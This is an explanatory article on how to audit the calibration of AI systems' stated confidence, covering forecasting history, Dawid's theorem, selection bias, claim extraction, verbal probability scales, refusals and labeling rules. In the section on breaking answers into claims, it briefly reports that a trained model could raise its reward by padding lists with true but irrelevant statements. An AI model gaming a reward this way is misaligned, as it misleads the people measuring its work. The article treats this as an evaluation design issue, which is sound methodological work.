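# Auditing the calibration of AI systems over many claims

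## Why a probabilistic claim can only be checked as one of many

In forecasting and statistics, calibration is the agreement between the probabilities someone assigns to claims and how often those claims turn out to be true. To audit an AI system's calibration, an auditor collects many claims to which the system attached some degree of confidence, finds out which were correct, and compares the system's confidence with how often it was right. Meteorologists have checked weather forecasts in roughly this way for more than a century. Researchers now do the same with language models, which attach phrases such as "probably" or "90% sure" to answers on almost any subject.

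An audit needs many claims because a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. Suppose a system tells an investor that a merger has a 70% chance of closing by June. If the merger closes, that is consistent with 70%, but also with 55% and 95%. If it collapses, that is consistent with 70% too, since the system left a 30% chance of it. A single outcome can contradict only a claim made at 0% or 100%. *Calibration of probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982), a review of psychological research on the subject, gives a numerical example. One false proposition rated at 0.7 does not invalidate the rating. But if a judge gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 prove true, something is wrong with the ratings.

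A *claim* is one statement that an auditor can judge correct or incorrect on its own, here "the merger closes by June". The *stated confidence* is the probability of being correct that the system attaches to the claim, in numbers or in words, here 70%. A system has good *calibration* if the share of correct claims at each level of stated confidence matches that level. *Overconfidence* is the amount by which average stated confidence exceeds the share correct, and *underconfidence* is the amount by which it falls short. The *base rate* is the share of correct claims in the population, which is the full set of claims the audit is meant to draw conclusions about.

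In an invented example, a system makes five claims at 80% confidence and five at 60%. Four of the 80% claims and three of the 60% claims prove correct, so confidence matches frequency at both levels. The average confidence and the base rate are both 70%. If instead only three of the 80% claims and two of the 60% claims are correct, the base rate drops to 50% while the average confidence stays at 70%, so the overconfidence is 20 percentage points. That gap isn't enough to conclude that the system is miscalibrated. If the claims are independent, a perfectly calibrated system would get five or fewer of these ten right about one time in seven.

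### How much one claim does show

A single claim still provides some evidence, and the likelihood ratio measures exactly how much. This ratio is the probability of the outcome if one description of the system is true, divided by its probability if a rival description is true.

A system that states 99% confidence might be calibrated, and right 99% of the time at that level, or overconfident, and right only 80% of the time. A wrong claim has a probability of 1% if the system is calibrated and 20% if it is overconfident, so a single wrong claim favours overconfidence by 20 to 1. A user who had given overconfidence a 1% chance beforehand should now give it about 17%. A correct claim is much weaker evidence, favouring calibration by 99 to 80.

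A single wrong claim at moderate confidence is weak evidence of miscalibration. If a system states 70% confidence, a wrong claim has a probability of 30% if the system is calibrated and 50% if it is right only half the time, so one error favours miscalibration by only 5 to 3. The evidence grows with the number of claims. If five of ten independent claims at 70% are correct, the result favours the 50% accuracy rate by about 2.4 to 1, and if fifty of a hundred are correct, by about 6,000 to 1.

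The outcome of a real one-off judgement is usually weak evidence about whether the stated probability was right. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014), a survey of what a probability for a single case could mean, uses the example of Barack Obama, who described the odds that Osama bin Laden was in the house the Americans raided as "a 55/45 situation". Bin Laden was there. If an adviser had said 95%, this outcome would favour the adviser's number over Obama's by a factor of only 1.7, which is too little to show which number was right to hold.

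The 20 to 1 ratio applies only to a claim that someone picked before knowing how it came out. A calibrated system that makes 10,000 claims at 99% confidence will get about 100 of them wrong, so a critic who looks for a mistake will find one. The critic would have found one with either kind of system, so the mistake is almost no evidence of which kind it is.

A reader can also check the reasons given for a single claim before the outcome is known. If the system gives a 70% chance that the merger closes by June because a regulator has approved it, the reader can look up whether the regulator did, and set the claim aside if not. But this doesn't check the probability itself. Sound reasons don't settle whether the probability should be 70% or 60%, and a merger can close even if every reason given for expecting it was wrong. Lichtenstein and colleagues drew on an older distinction between two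 ways an assessment can be good: it can express real beliefs and obey the rules of probability, or it can contain knowledge of the topic. Calibration is different from both. Inspecting one answer can reveal ignorance or a contradiction, such as a 70% chance that the merger closes by June and a 50% chance that it does not, but measuring calibration requires comparing many claims with their outcomes.

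### The weather forecasters

The method comes from weather forecasting, where forecasters make the same kind of claim every day and can soon check it against a rain gauge. In *Calibration of Probabilities* (1976), an earlier version of their review, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips traced the practice to W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia. In 1906 Cooke published results for 1,951 predictions to which he had assigned weights. Those he had marked "almost certain to be verified" came true 98.5% of the time, those of "normal probability" 93.8%, and those marked "doubtful" 78.7%.

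The US National Weather Service has issued rain probabilities to the public since 1965, according to *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting*. Lichtenstein and colleagues reported an average gap of three percentage points between the stated probability and the frequency of rain, across more than 16,800 forecasts made in 1967 and 1968 for the nearest forecast period. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from American operational and experimental programmes that weather forecasters can give reliable probabilities. "Reliable" is the meteorologists' word for calibrated.

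Forecasters had done worse in 1951, when eight of them in Salt Lake City gave probabilities of rain that were too high across most of the range. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that the forecasters were hedging, since people are more forgiving when predicted rain doesn't come than when they get caught in rain they didn't expect. No single wet or dry day could have revealed this bias, which showed up over 1,095 predictions.

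### What a forecaster is committed to

Philip Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) gives the standard answer to a forecaster who objects that an auditor should not add up separate judgements, each made on its own evidence. Its theorem concerns a coherent forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, so that nobody can combine them into bets that are certain to lose. Each day the forecaster gives a probability for some event, knowing how all the earlier events turned out.

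Now let somebody else pick a test set of days. The choice can be as arbitrary as they like, and they may use everything known by the evening before, including the forecast itself. They may not use the outcome of the day they are choosing. Dawid calls such a selection admissible. "Every day with a forecast near 30%" is admissible, and so is "every Tuesday after two days of rain". For the first *k* days, take the share of selected days on which the event happened, *p*<sub>k</sub>, and the average forecast on those same days, π<sub>k</sub>. The theorem is that the forecaster must be certain, in the sense of giving it probability one, that

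*p*<sub>k</sub> − π<sub>k</sub> → 0

as the number of selected days grows without limit.

According to the forecaster, the event on each selected day has exactly the probability just stated for it, whatever happened before. The difference between outcome and forecast therefore has an expected value of zero each day. These differences don't tend to accumulate in one direction, so their average approaches zero as the test set grows.

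Under this theorem, forecasters must expect to be calibrated, but they may not be. The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, pointed out that a person who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent. But if the frequencies differ from the forecasts on a long admissible test set, something has happened that the forecaster had ruled out, which gives an auditor grounds to challenge the forecasts. Dawid later described calibration as a minimal "sanity check" for this reason.

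Dawid found the result awkward for human forecasters, because it requires a coherent person to dismiss the possibility of being miscalibrated, even though many people plainly are. He saw no such problem for "a constructed statistical system", such as a program for medical diagnosis. People use such a program tentatively and change or discard it once its predictions clash with reality, and the same is true of an AI system.

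The theorem concerns an endless sequence of forecasts, and as Kadane objected, no finite run of outcomes strictly contradicts a statement about a limit. An audit therefore needs ordinary statistical reasoning about how large a calibration gap chance alone could produce. The theorem also assumes that the forecaster learns the earlier outcomes. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) found that without this feedback, a forecaster who regards the events as interchangeable expects to be calibrated only if they also regard the events as independent.

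This restriction matters for a language model that produces a thousand claims in one batch, because it gets no feedback between them. Suppose a hundred mergers all depend on one court ruling, and there is a 70% chance that the court allows them. A system should then state 70% for each merger, but either all hundred will close or none will. An auditor who counted them as a hundred separate tests would report a gap of 30 points if they closed or 70 if they didn't, even though the system had made no error.

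Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, also showed a stronger result, that any two sequences of forecasts that both meet the calibration criterion, relative to the same information, must agree in the long run. Demanding enough tests therefore leave little freedom over the forecasts as a whole, but they don't constrain any single forecast, because, as Dawid noted, a forecaster could alter a finite number of them and still pass. *The calibration question* (1984), a paper in a philosophy of science journal, concluded more bluntly that long-run frequencies are irrelevant to evaluating the probability of any particular event, and proposed treating calibration as a feature of a person's entire body of opinion. That conclusion seems too strong for someone deciding how far to trust the next claim, but it is right about the merger, since no tally of other claims can show that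 70% was the correct figure for that deal.

### Choosing claims after the outcome

Everything above depends on choosing the test set without knowing the outcomes. Dawid observed that the theorem must fail otherwise, because an auditor who knows the outcomes can pick only the dry days, making the frequency of rain zero whatever the forecasts were. Similarly, a newspaper that collects an AI system's blunders lowers its measured accuracy, and a vendor that collects its successes raises it.

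Selecting cases by outcome can also make a bad forecaster look better than an ideal one, so checking only disasters can reward forecasters who always predict disaster. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 observations and two forecasters. One made the best possible use of the available information, and the other, the "extremist", added 2.5 to each of those forecasts. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the good forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. On only the largest 5% of observations, the extremist scored better, with an error of 1.61 against 2.12 for the good forecaster.

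The same selection problem has confused recent comparisons of AI weather models. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with a leading physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physics-based model generally did best when the scoring included only occasions on which a record was broken. But it had forecast about one and a half times as many heat records as occurred, and 65% of those forecasts were false alarms, which that scoring ignores. On a score that counted false alarms, it did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times. This doesn't quite show that the AI models are better, because the second score can penalize a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. The models forecast temperatures and wind speeds rather than probabilities, but the selection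 problem is the same.

Outcomes can also unintentionally affect which claims get checked. An auditor who checks only the merger claims settled by April will count deals that closed early but miss those running late, which won't be settled until June. The sample then contains too many correct claims, and the system looks less confident than it should be. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found this problem in an existing set of test questions for AI forecasters, where at least 3.8% concerned events that had resolved before their deadline. For example, "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can enter such a set before 2036 only if the answer is yes. They propose keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the check.

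Sorting claims by stated confidence avoids this risk because the system stated its confidence before the outcome was known. An auditor can therefore take every claim made at 90% and count how many were correct, but should not select the incorrect claims and then check how confident the system had been. Lerch and colleagues make the same point about grouping forecasts in general.

Calibration is different from accuracy. A system that states 55% confidence in each claim and is right on 55% of them is calibrated, while one that states 99% and is right on 95% is overconfident. A forecast can also be calibrated without being useful. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the chance of rain every day is calibrated, but this doesn't help people decide which days to take an umbrella.

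## Choosing the claims and recording the stated confidence

An auditor first has to define the population of claims, because the result holds only for that population. The definition should name the model version, the users, the settings and the period. A product name is not specific enough, because it can cover more than one model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 at launch as having a router that sends each question either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length. On prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found errors in 9.6% of the fast model's claims and 4.5% of the reasoning model's. Models also change under the same name, and OpenAI warns that its scores for models already in service may differ from those it published at launch.

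The settings include whether the system can search the web, how long it reasons and what instructions a developer has given it. ChatGPT browses the web by default, but many programs that call the same models directly do not, so an audit of one is weak evidence of the other's calibration.

### Real use and benchmark questions

Benchmarks are convenient because their questions come with answers and every model can be given the same ones. But benchmark results can differ greatly from results in real use. SimpleQA, for example, is a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models. Without web access, GPT-5's reasoning model got 40% of them wrong, declined about 5% and got 55% right. Web access explains part of the gap between that 40% and the 4.5% error rate above, and the choice of questions probably explains much of the rest.

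The choice of prompts affects measured calibration. If the model attached 95% confidence to every claim, OpenAI's error rates imply that it would be almost perfectly calibrated on the ChatGPT prompts. On the SimpleQA questions it answered, 58% of its answers were right, so it would be overconfident by 37 percentage points.

Real conversations can also mislead if the auditor's sample is unusual. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests factual accuracy on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing errors. This is a reasonable way to compare a new model with an old one on difficult material, but OpenAI cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Such documents also tend to report only error rates. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine recent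 model releases and found no calibration results in any of them.

To sample real use, the auditor needs a list to draw from, which statisticians call a sampling frame. The natural frame is a log of every conversation in the chosen period. The auditor draws conversations at random from the log and takes claims from each. If the log is missing customers who opted out of data sharing, the audit doesn't cover them.

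Sampling one claim per answer avoids correlation between claims from the same answer, but it gives short answers too much weight. Suppose 100 answers contain two claims each and another 100 contain eight each. The long answers contain 80% of the claims but would supply only half of the sample. Weighting each sampled claim by the number of claims in its answer corrects this.

### Breaking an answer into claims

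A long answer can mix correct and incorrect statements, so the auditor has to split it up. Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, describe a pipeline with five stages:

1. The system answers the question, several times if the method needs repeated answers.
2. A second model, here GPT-4o-mini, extracts the claims. Each must make one assertion in at most 15 words and be understandable without the rest of the answer, so the extractor replaces pronouns with names.
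3. A verifier, which can be another model or a web search, assesses each claim.
4. The pipeline turns the verifier's output into a confidence between 0 and 1.
5. It rescales these numbers using examples with known answers and, if necessary, combines them into one score for the whole response.

An auditor can use the first two stages but should be careful with the others. The confidence in stage 4 comes from a check made after the answer was written, and may be quite different from the confidence the user read. Stage 5 corrects miscalibration, which is useful in a product, but an audit of the corrected numbers would miss the miscalibration that users face.

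The extractor found three to five claims in a typical answer to a trivia question. Abbasli and colleagues inspected only 50 examples by hand and put extraction errors at below 8–12% of claims. An error rate near the top of that range could easily hide or create a calibration gap of a few points. The errors they describe are claims that still contain two assertions and claims that make no sense outside the answer. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) separates the two operations involved, using "decomposition" for splitting a sentence and "decontextualization" for adding back the information that each piece needs.

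Splitting a claim can also distort its confidence. If a system gives a 70% chance that a merger will close by June *and* that the buyer's shares will rise, the 70% applies to both events happening, not to each one separately. Each event must be at least 70% likely, and about 84% likely if the two are independent and equally likely. The auditor should keep such a claim whole unless the system gave a confidence for each part.

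Qualifiers are easy to lose when extracting claims. For example, a system might answer, "If the regulator approves the deal by April, it will probably close by June." A careless extractor produces "The deal will close by June", dropping both the condition and the "probably". If the regulator then blocks the deal, the auditor will record a confident error that the system never made. A word limit makes dropped qualifiers more likely, since a claim with two conditions can easily exceed 15 words.

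Some extraction prompts deliberately remove hedges. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026), a project on answering questions from retrieved documents, uses a prompt that leaves out both hedges and citations. This is sensible for testing whether a document supports a statement, but it would delete the stated confidence that a calibration audit measures. *TriQua* (2026) uses a format better suited to an audit, which keeps details such as context, cause, sequence and source attached to the basic fact. An auditor can also copy the exact hedge into a separate column before extraction starts.

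Trivial claims cause the opposite problem by adding statements nobody needed to check. From the answer above, an extractor could produce "The deal requires a regulator's approval" and "April comes before June". Suppose a sample has 800 trivial claims, all made at 99% confidence and 99% correct, and 200 substantive claims, all made at 80% confidence and only 50% correct. The system is overconfident by 30 percentage points on the substantive claims, but by only 6 overall.

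Padding is a particular risk when the system writes its own list of claims. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a model to write such a list, with a confidence beside each claim. They needed a relevance rule because otherwise the model could increase its reward by adding true statements that didn't address the question. They also subtracted 0.6 points for every claim and added 1 point for every correct one, so an extra claim raised the expected score only if it had more than a 60% chance of being right. An audit can't penalize the system for padding, but it can adopt the relevance rule. OpenAI's graders similarly list only the factual claims relevant to the prompt.

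The auditor also needs rules for what to leave out. *CREDENCE* (2026), a framework for claim extraction, excludes near-duplicates, which matters when a long answer repeats its main points at the end. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating everything as checkable includes examples and hypotheticals and can penalize a model unfairly. The auditor must also exclude vague statements such as "the deal could run into difficulties", since hardly any outcome would make them wrong, but should count them, because if a system is vague about every hard question, the audit will cover only its easy claims.

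### Where the confidence comes from

There are several ways to get a confidence for the same claim, and they often disagree.

The most direct record of a system's stated confidence is a number it volunteers, such as "a 70% chance", which is exactly what the user saw. But if the system volunteers numbers only on certain subjects, the audit covers only those subjects.

An auditor can instead ask the system to state its confidence as a number, which works for almost any claim. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that the numbers ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude gave were usually better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the calibration error on a standard measure. But *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that later evaluations found systematic overconfidence, large effects from the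 wording of the request, and no way of asking that was always best.

Asking a model about a claim can raise its stated confidence, because seeing the claim in the question makes it seem more credible. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, give the example of a model that knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan. Asked about each year separately, it may say it is 60% confident that he was born in 1980 and 60% confident that he was born in 1990. They also found that confidence scores tend to bunch at the top of the scale, where they no longer separate good answers from bad ones.

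Token probabilities come from inside the model. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole sequence. Since long sequences always come out less probable, researchers usually take the average per token, in the form

*p*(*y* | *x*)<sup>1/*T*</sup>

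where *x* is the question, *y* the answer and *T* its length in tokens. This measures how probable the wording is. A model that is certain about a merger might split its probability between "closes by June" and "completes before July", and each phrasing would then look doubtful. Many commercial systems don't reveal these probabilities at all.

Measuring confidence by agreement across repeated answers avoids the problem of wording. For example, if the auditor asks the same question ten times and seven answers contain the claim, the auditor records 70% confidence. This takes more computing and requires a rule for when two claims mean the same thing. It also fails when a model repeats the same mistake in all ten answers, because the false claim then gets 100% confidence.

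Good calibration on one of these measures doesn't guarantee good calibration on another. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) followed several of them through the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. After one more message from the user, calibration error fell for the model's stated confidence, rose for its token probabilities, and didn't change for the probability it puts on "true" when asked whether its answer is true. The evidence covers only this model answering short factual questions, but one case is enough to show that the measures aren't interchangeable.

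Wang and Stengel-Eskin found a related mismatch in another small model, Qwen3-8B. The answer it was most likely to produce matched the answer it rated most likely to be correct on only 592 of 1,000 trivia questions.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that evaluators should always state which kind of confidence they are testing. An audit meant to tell users how far to trust what they read should test the confidence expressed in the answer's numbers and words. Token probabilities are more useful to an engineer whose software reads them directly. If the auditor asks the system for numbers, they should do so in the same words and at the same point in every conversation, because Tran found that stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even where accuracy didn't.

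### Turning words into numbers

Most people see a system's confidence expressed in words, which they interpret very differently. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models and people express doubt, people use and interpret "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. They also take the same word to mean a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe, so "a complication is possible" may sound more probable when the complication is dangerous than when it is mild.

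In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models to assign probabilities to 11 expressions of likelihood. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but gave somewhat higher numbers for most of them. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at 37%.

They also tested whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave the model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number that word represented. GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Four of the smaller models had larger errors than they would have had by always answering 50, which would miss by about 25 points.

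But a model can define a confidence phrase sensibly and still misuse it. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer science questions using confidence phrases from a list, then calculated which probability for each phrase best predicted whether the answer was right.

| Phrase | How people read it | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
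| almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

The fitted values shouldn't be taken as frequencies. It is hard to believe that every answer marked "likely" was wrong, and a scale running from exactly 0 to exactly 1 looks stretched to fit. Rare phrases also give unstable estimates. Still, it is troubling that "very likely" falls well below "I think". GPT-4o, one of the models Petridis and colleagues tested, returned to within about 7 points of the original number in their tests. So it defined the words fairly consistently but didn't follow those definitions in its answers. Duan and colleagues also found that the best values depend on the model, so a scale fitted to one system may not suit another.

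For an audit of what users can rely on, the scale that assigns percentages to words like "likely" should reflect how readers understand them, and the auditor should set it before seeing any results. Suppose 72 of 100 claims marked "likely" turn out to be correct. An auditor who had set "likely" at 80% would report overconfidence of 8 points, while one who had set it at 70% would report underconfidence of 2 points. The word has no exact numerical meaning, so the difference comes entirely from the auditor's choice.

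Defining a word like "likely" as a range of probabilities is fairer than defining it as a single number. If the auditor has defined "likely" as 66–100%, then 72 correct claims out of 100 are consistent with it. Fifty are not, because if the claims are independent and the true rate is at least 66%, a result that low would occur less than one time in a thousand. A wide range is easy to satisfy, though, since a system passes whether its "likely" claims are right 67% or 99% of the time. The auditor can make the test harder by also requiring that "very likely" claims are right more often than "likely" ones.

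Negative words need their own entries. "The merger is unlikely to close by June" is easiest to handle as a claim that it will *not* close by June. But it would be wrong to give that claim the range for "likely", because the values people assign to "likely" and "unlikely" don't add up to 100%. In the human data that Petridis and colleagues used, the averages add up to 85%.

### Refusals and claims with no hedge

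A system that declines a question makes no claim, so its refusals change which claims are audited. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions, got 22% right, and got 26% wrong. o4-mini declined 1%, got 24% right, and got 75% wrong. Their accuracy over all questions is almost the same, but over the questions they answered, it is 46% for GPT-5-thinking-mini and 24% for o4-mini. An audit of the claims they made would compare answers to different sets of questions.

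Refusals can remove correct answers as well as mistakes. When Tran offered Qwen2.5-7B the option to abstain, it declined 94% of the questions it had persistently got wrong, but also 62% of those it had got right. An audit should therefore report how many questions the system declined. It also needs a rule for partial refusals. "I don't know, but probably 1987" contains a claim, and dropping such answers would remove the uncertain end of the scale. Liu and Wang's model can also delete its low-confidence claims before it writes the final answer, and an auditor who sees only that answer can't count them.

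How often a system guesses does not determine how well calibrated it is. One way to measure guessing is to take the questions a system failed to answer correctly and calculate how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. From the figures above, this rate is 33% for GPT-5-thinking-mini and 99% for o4-mini. o4-mini could still have been calibrated if it had attached 24% confidence to every answer, since 24% of its answers were right. A system that declines whenever it is unsure can be badly calibrated on the questions it does answer, for instance if it gives 60% confidence to answers that are always correct.

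Many claims carry no hedge. "The merger closed in June" sounds certain, but the system hasn't given a probability. The auditor can assign one, but the choice may determine whether the system appears overconfident or underconfident. For example, if all the claims behind the 4.5% error rate of GPT-5's reasoning model were unhedged, the model would be overconfident by 3.5 points at an assigned confidence of 99%. It would be underconfident by half a point at 95% and by 5.5 points at 90%.

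It is better to keep unhedged claims in a separate category and report the share that were correct. Readers can then compare that share with how reliable they had assumed such claims to be. If the auditor needs a single figure for all claims, the report should show how that figure changes with the confidence assigned to the unhedged ones.

### What to fix in writing beforehand

Each of these choices can change the result, so the auditor should make them all before checking any claim. The table shows part of an audit plan for a hypothetical investment assistant.

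| Decision | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Population | Claims about mergers that the 1 March version gave to paying customers during March, with web search on |
| Sampling | A random draw from all logged conversations, excluding customers who opted out; one claim per answer, weighted by the number of eligible claims |
| Extraction | One fixed model and prompt, used on the final answer only; dates and conditions stay in the claim; the exact hedge goes in its own column |
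| Exclusions | Duplicates, vague statements and restatements of the question, with a count of each |
| Conditional claims | Included only if the condition came true; the rest counted separately |
| Confidence | The words and numbers in the answer; numbers obtained by asking go in a separate analysis |
| Verbal scale | "Likely" and "probably" 66–100%; "almost certain" 90–100%; "possible" reported but not tested |
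| Refusals | Counted; a guess that follows "I don't know" is a claim |
| Unhedged claims | A separate category; the overall figure shown at 90%, 95% and 99% |

Extracting claims only from final answers avoids a problem that Abbasli and colleagues had with DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning. When they extracted claims from the whole text, they got many intermediate steps that had little to do with how far to trust the conclusion.

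It helps to have two people first apply the plan separately to conversations outside the sample. If they extract different claims or read the same hedge differently, the rules need more detail. The auditor should then date the plan and give a copy to someone with no stake in the result. Some later changes will be unavoidable, such as when the system uses a hedge missing from the scale. The final report should list these changes and, where possible, also give the result under the original rules.

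## Deciding which claims were correct

Once the plan is fixed, each sampled claim needs a *label* of correct or incorrect. The label has to come from a source other than the system under audit, such as an answer key, a public record, a person who looks the matter up, or a *judge model* (an AI model that labels claims in place of a person).

### Why the labels must come from outside

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) compares two possible worlds to show that a system's calibration gap can't be measured from its output alone. In an invented example, a system makes 1,000 claims about mergers, all at 90% confidence. In one world 900 of them are correct, so the system is calibrated. In the other only 600 are correct, so it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. The system's output is the same in both worlds, so any method that looks only at that output must give the same estimate of the gap.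 An estimate of either zero or 30 points would be wrong by 30 points in one of the worlds. An estimate of 15 has the smallest worst-case error, because it is wrong by 15 points in both.

In general, if the gap in the second world is δ, an estimate made without labels must be off by at least δ/2 in one of the two worlds. Looking at more unlabeled claims doesn't reduce this error, but labeling more claims does, and most of Wang's paper is about how quickly. Wang also states the bound as a fixed error of at least 50 points, but that requires a gap of 100 points between confidence and accuracy. At 90% confidence, the gap can't exceed 90 points even if every claim is wrong, so the δ/2 bound is safer to use.

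The proof shows only that every label-free method fails in some situation, so Wang goes too far in concluding that self-evaluation gives "exactly zero information about calibration". Logic alone can sometimes reveal overconfidence. If a system gives 60% confidence to each of four answers and only one can be right, at most 25% of those claims are correct, so the system is overconfident on them by at least 35 percentage points. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) uses a check of this kind, comparing a model's total confidence over four options with 100%. A system can pass this check and still be badly calibrated, because its confidences can add up to 100% and still favor the wrong answers.

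Wang applies the result to judge models too, however capable, if they are given only the questions and answers. But a capable judge also has information from its training. If it learned in training that a merger collapsed, it has information about the outcome that the audit didn't supply, and its verdict could differ between the two worlds. The usefulness of that information depends on how often the judge is right, and measuring this requires claims whose labels are already known.

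Asking the audited system again is a poor way to check its claims, because it may repeat its errors. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, a September 2026 study, tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 trivia questions, then asked each model every question three more times. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine errors in all three extra answers, and Sonnet repeated two of its eight in all three.

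### Forecasts, statistics and claims of absence

A forecast can't be labeled correct or incorrect until its deadline passes, and even then the outcome can be hard to find. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues had AI agents write 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025 and resolve them in January 2026. Three agents running Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for each answer, and one running Claude Opus 4.5 settled disagreements. An expert then resolved a random 100 by hand, taking about 13 minutes on each, and found four mistakes. The agents had answered two questions wrongly and should have discarded two others because the necessary data didn't exist. The researchers estimated the error rate at about 5%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

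Missing data seems to be a bigger obstacle than late events. In a sample of 50 unresolvable questions from *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark whose resolver relies on news, half failed because data wasn't available and 18% because the event or data release fell outside the time window. Evidence can also disappear. One of Bosse and colleagues' questions was whether the US transport department would list certain grants on its website within a given period. The Gemini agent checked the current page, saw a "last updated" date in the right range and gave an answer. The Opus agent, depending on its prompt, either found archived copies from the period or recognised that it couldn't verify the answer. An auditor can avoid this by saving the relevant pages on the day of the deadline.

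Checking a statistical claim often requires recomputing the statistic. *BootLoops* (2026), a toolkit for exact calculation, sorts published numbers into four classes: those it can reproduce from the published inputs, those that depend on an unstated convention, those that the published material leaves undetermined, and those it cannot examine at all. In one of its examples, monitoring sites meet or fail a public-health standard based on a three-year statistic, which the regulation truncates instead of rounding. A hypothetical value of 70.9 would become 70 if truncated and 71 if rounded, so the convention could determine whether the claim "the site met the limit of 70" is correct.

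Recomputing a figure checks the arithmetic but not earlier steps such as labelling. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, includes 24 recalculations of its own headline figures. All 24 matched, but the paper warns that the recalculations would have reproduced any mislabelled response. Dropping figures that nobody can reproduce would probably remove many of the system's worst claims from an audit. *Fisher-R1* (2026) drops such figures when turning published analyses into exercises for AI agents, which makes sense there because each exercise needs a reliable answer.

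Claims that something doesn't exist are even harder to check. A single objection refutes "no regulator has objected to the merger", but a search that finds none rarely confirms it. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) argues that finding nothing justifies a "no" only if the source is complete and covers the whole question. For example, if the question is whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title, an official index of all the titles can justify a "no". The top 20 search results can't, because they may miss a match, and a complete index of the main track can't, because it leaves out the other tracks.

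Models often miss this distinction. When Min and colleagues gave three small models evidence that didn't cover the question, the models still answered "no" in 37% of cases (Qwen3.5-9B), 41% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 76% (Gemma-4-12B). Telling Qwen the rule and asking it to answer "unknown" when in doubt cut its rate to 13%, but it then answered "unknown" in 31% of the cases where the evidence was complete. Larger models make the same mistake at least occasionally. Bosse and colleagues' Gemini agents wrongly resolved a question about additions to a US sanctions list because they treated a web search that found no additions as evidence that there had been none. Finding no news reports is better evidence that a major event didn't happen, since something like an American attack on Greenland would almost certainly be reported.

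Even a complete source may not go back far enough. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) points out that a system that keeps records for a limited period can receive a record on time and later drop it. An empty register of objections in June therefore doesn't prove that nobody had objected by April, unless the register keeps every entry.

Some claims of absence have to stay undecided. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes an AI research system's claim that earlier methods had not separately tested a certain idea. The abstracts of four related papers were available, but an abstract that doesn't mention a test can't show that nobody ran it. Both the automated checker and the human checker marked the claim unverifiable. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026), a literature review, suggests the sensible wording "not located under the protocol"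 for such cases.

### Rules for unresolved claims

An auditor therefore needs more than two possible verdicts, with rules written before the checking starts. These would cover most cases:

| Situation | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The deadline has not passed | Pending, even if the event has already happened |
| The sources neither support nor contradict the claim | Undecided |
| The answer depends on an unstated convention | Undecided, unless every reasonable convention gives the same answer |
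| A search finds nothing, but the source is partial | Undecided |
| A complete source covers the whole claim of absence and shows nothing | Correct |
| The data needed to settle the claim were never published | Undecided, with the reason noted |

The second rule needs particular emphasis with a judge model. Without it, a judge tends to treat claims the source doesn't mention as claims the source contradicts, and so counts too many as false. *LLMpedia* (2026), which tests a language model's encyclopedic knowledge, tells its judge to label a claim "insufficient", never "refuted", when the evidence doesn't address it, and gives the judge three worked examples.

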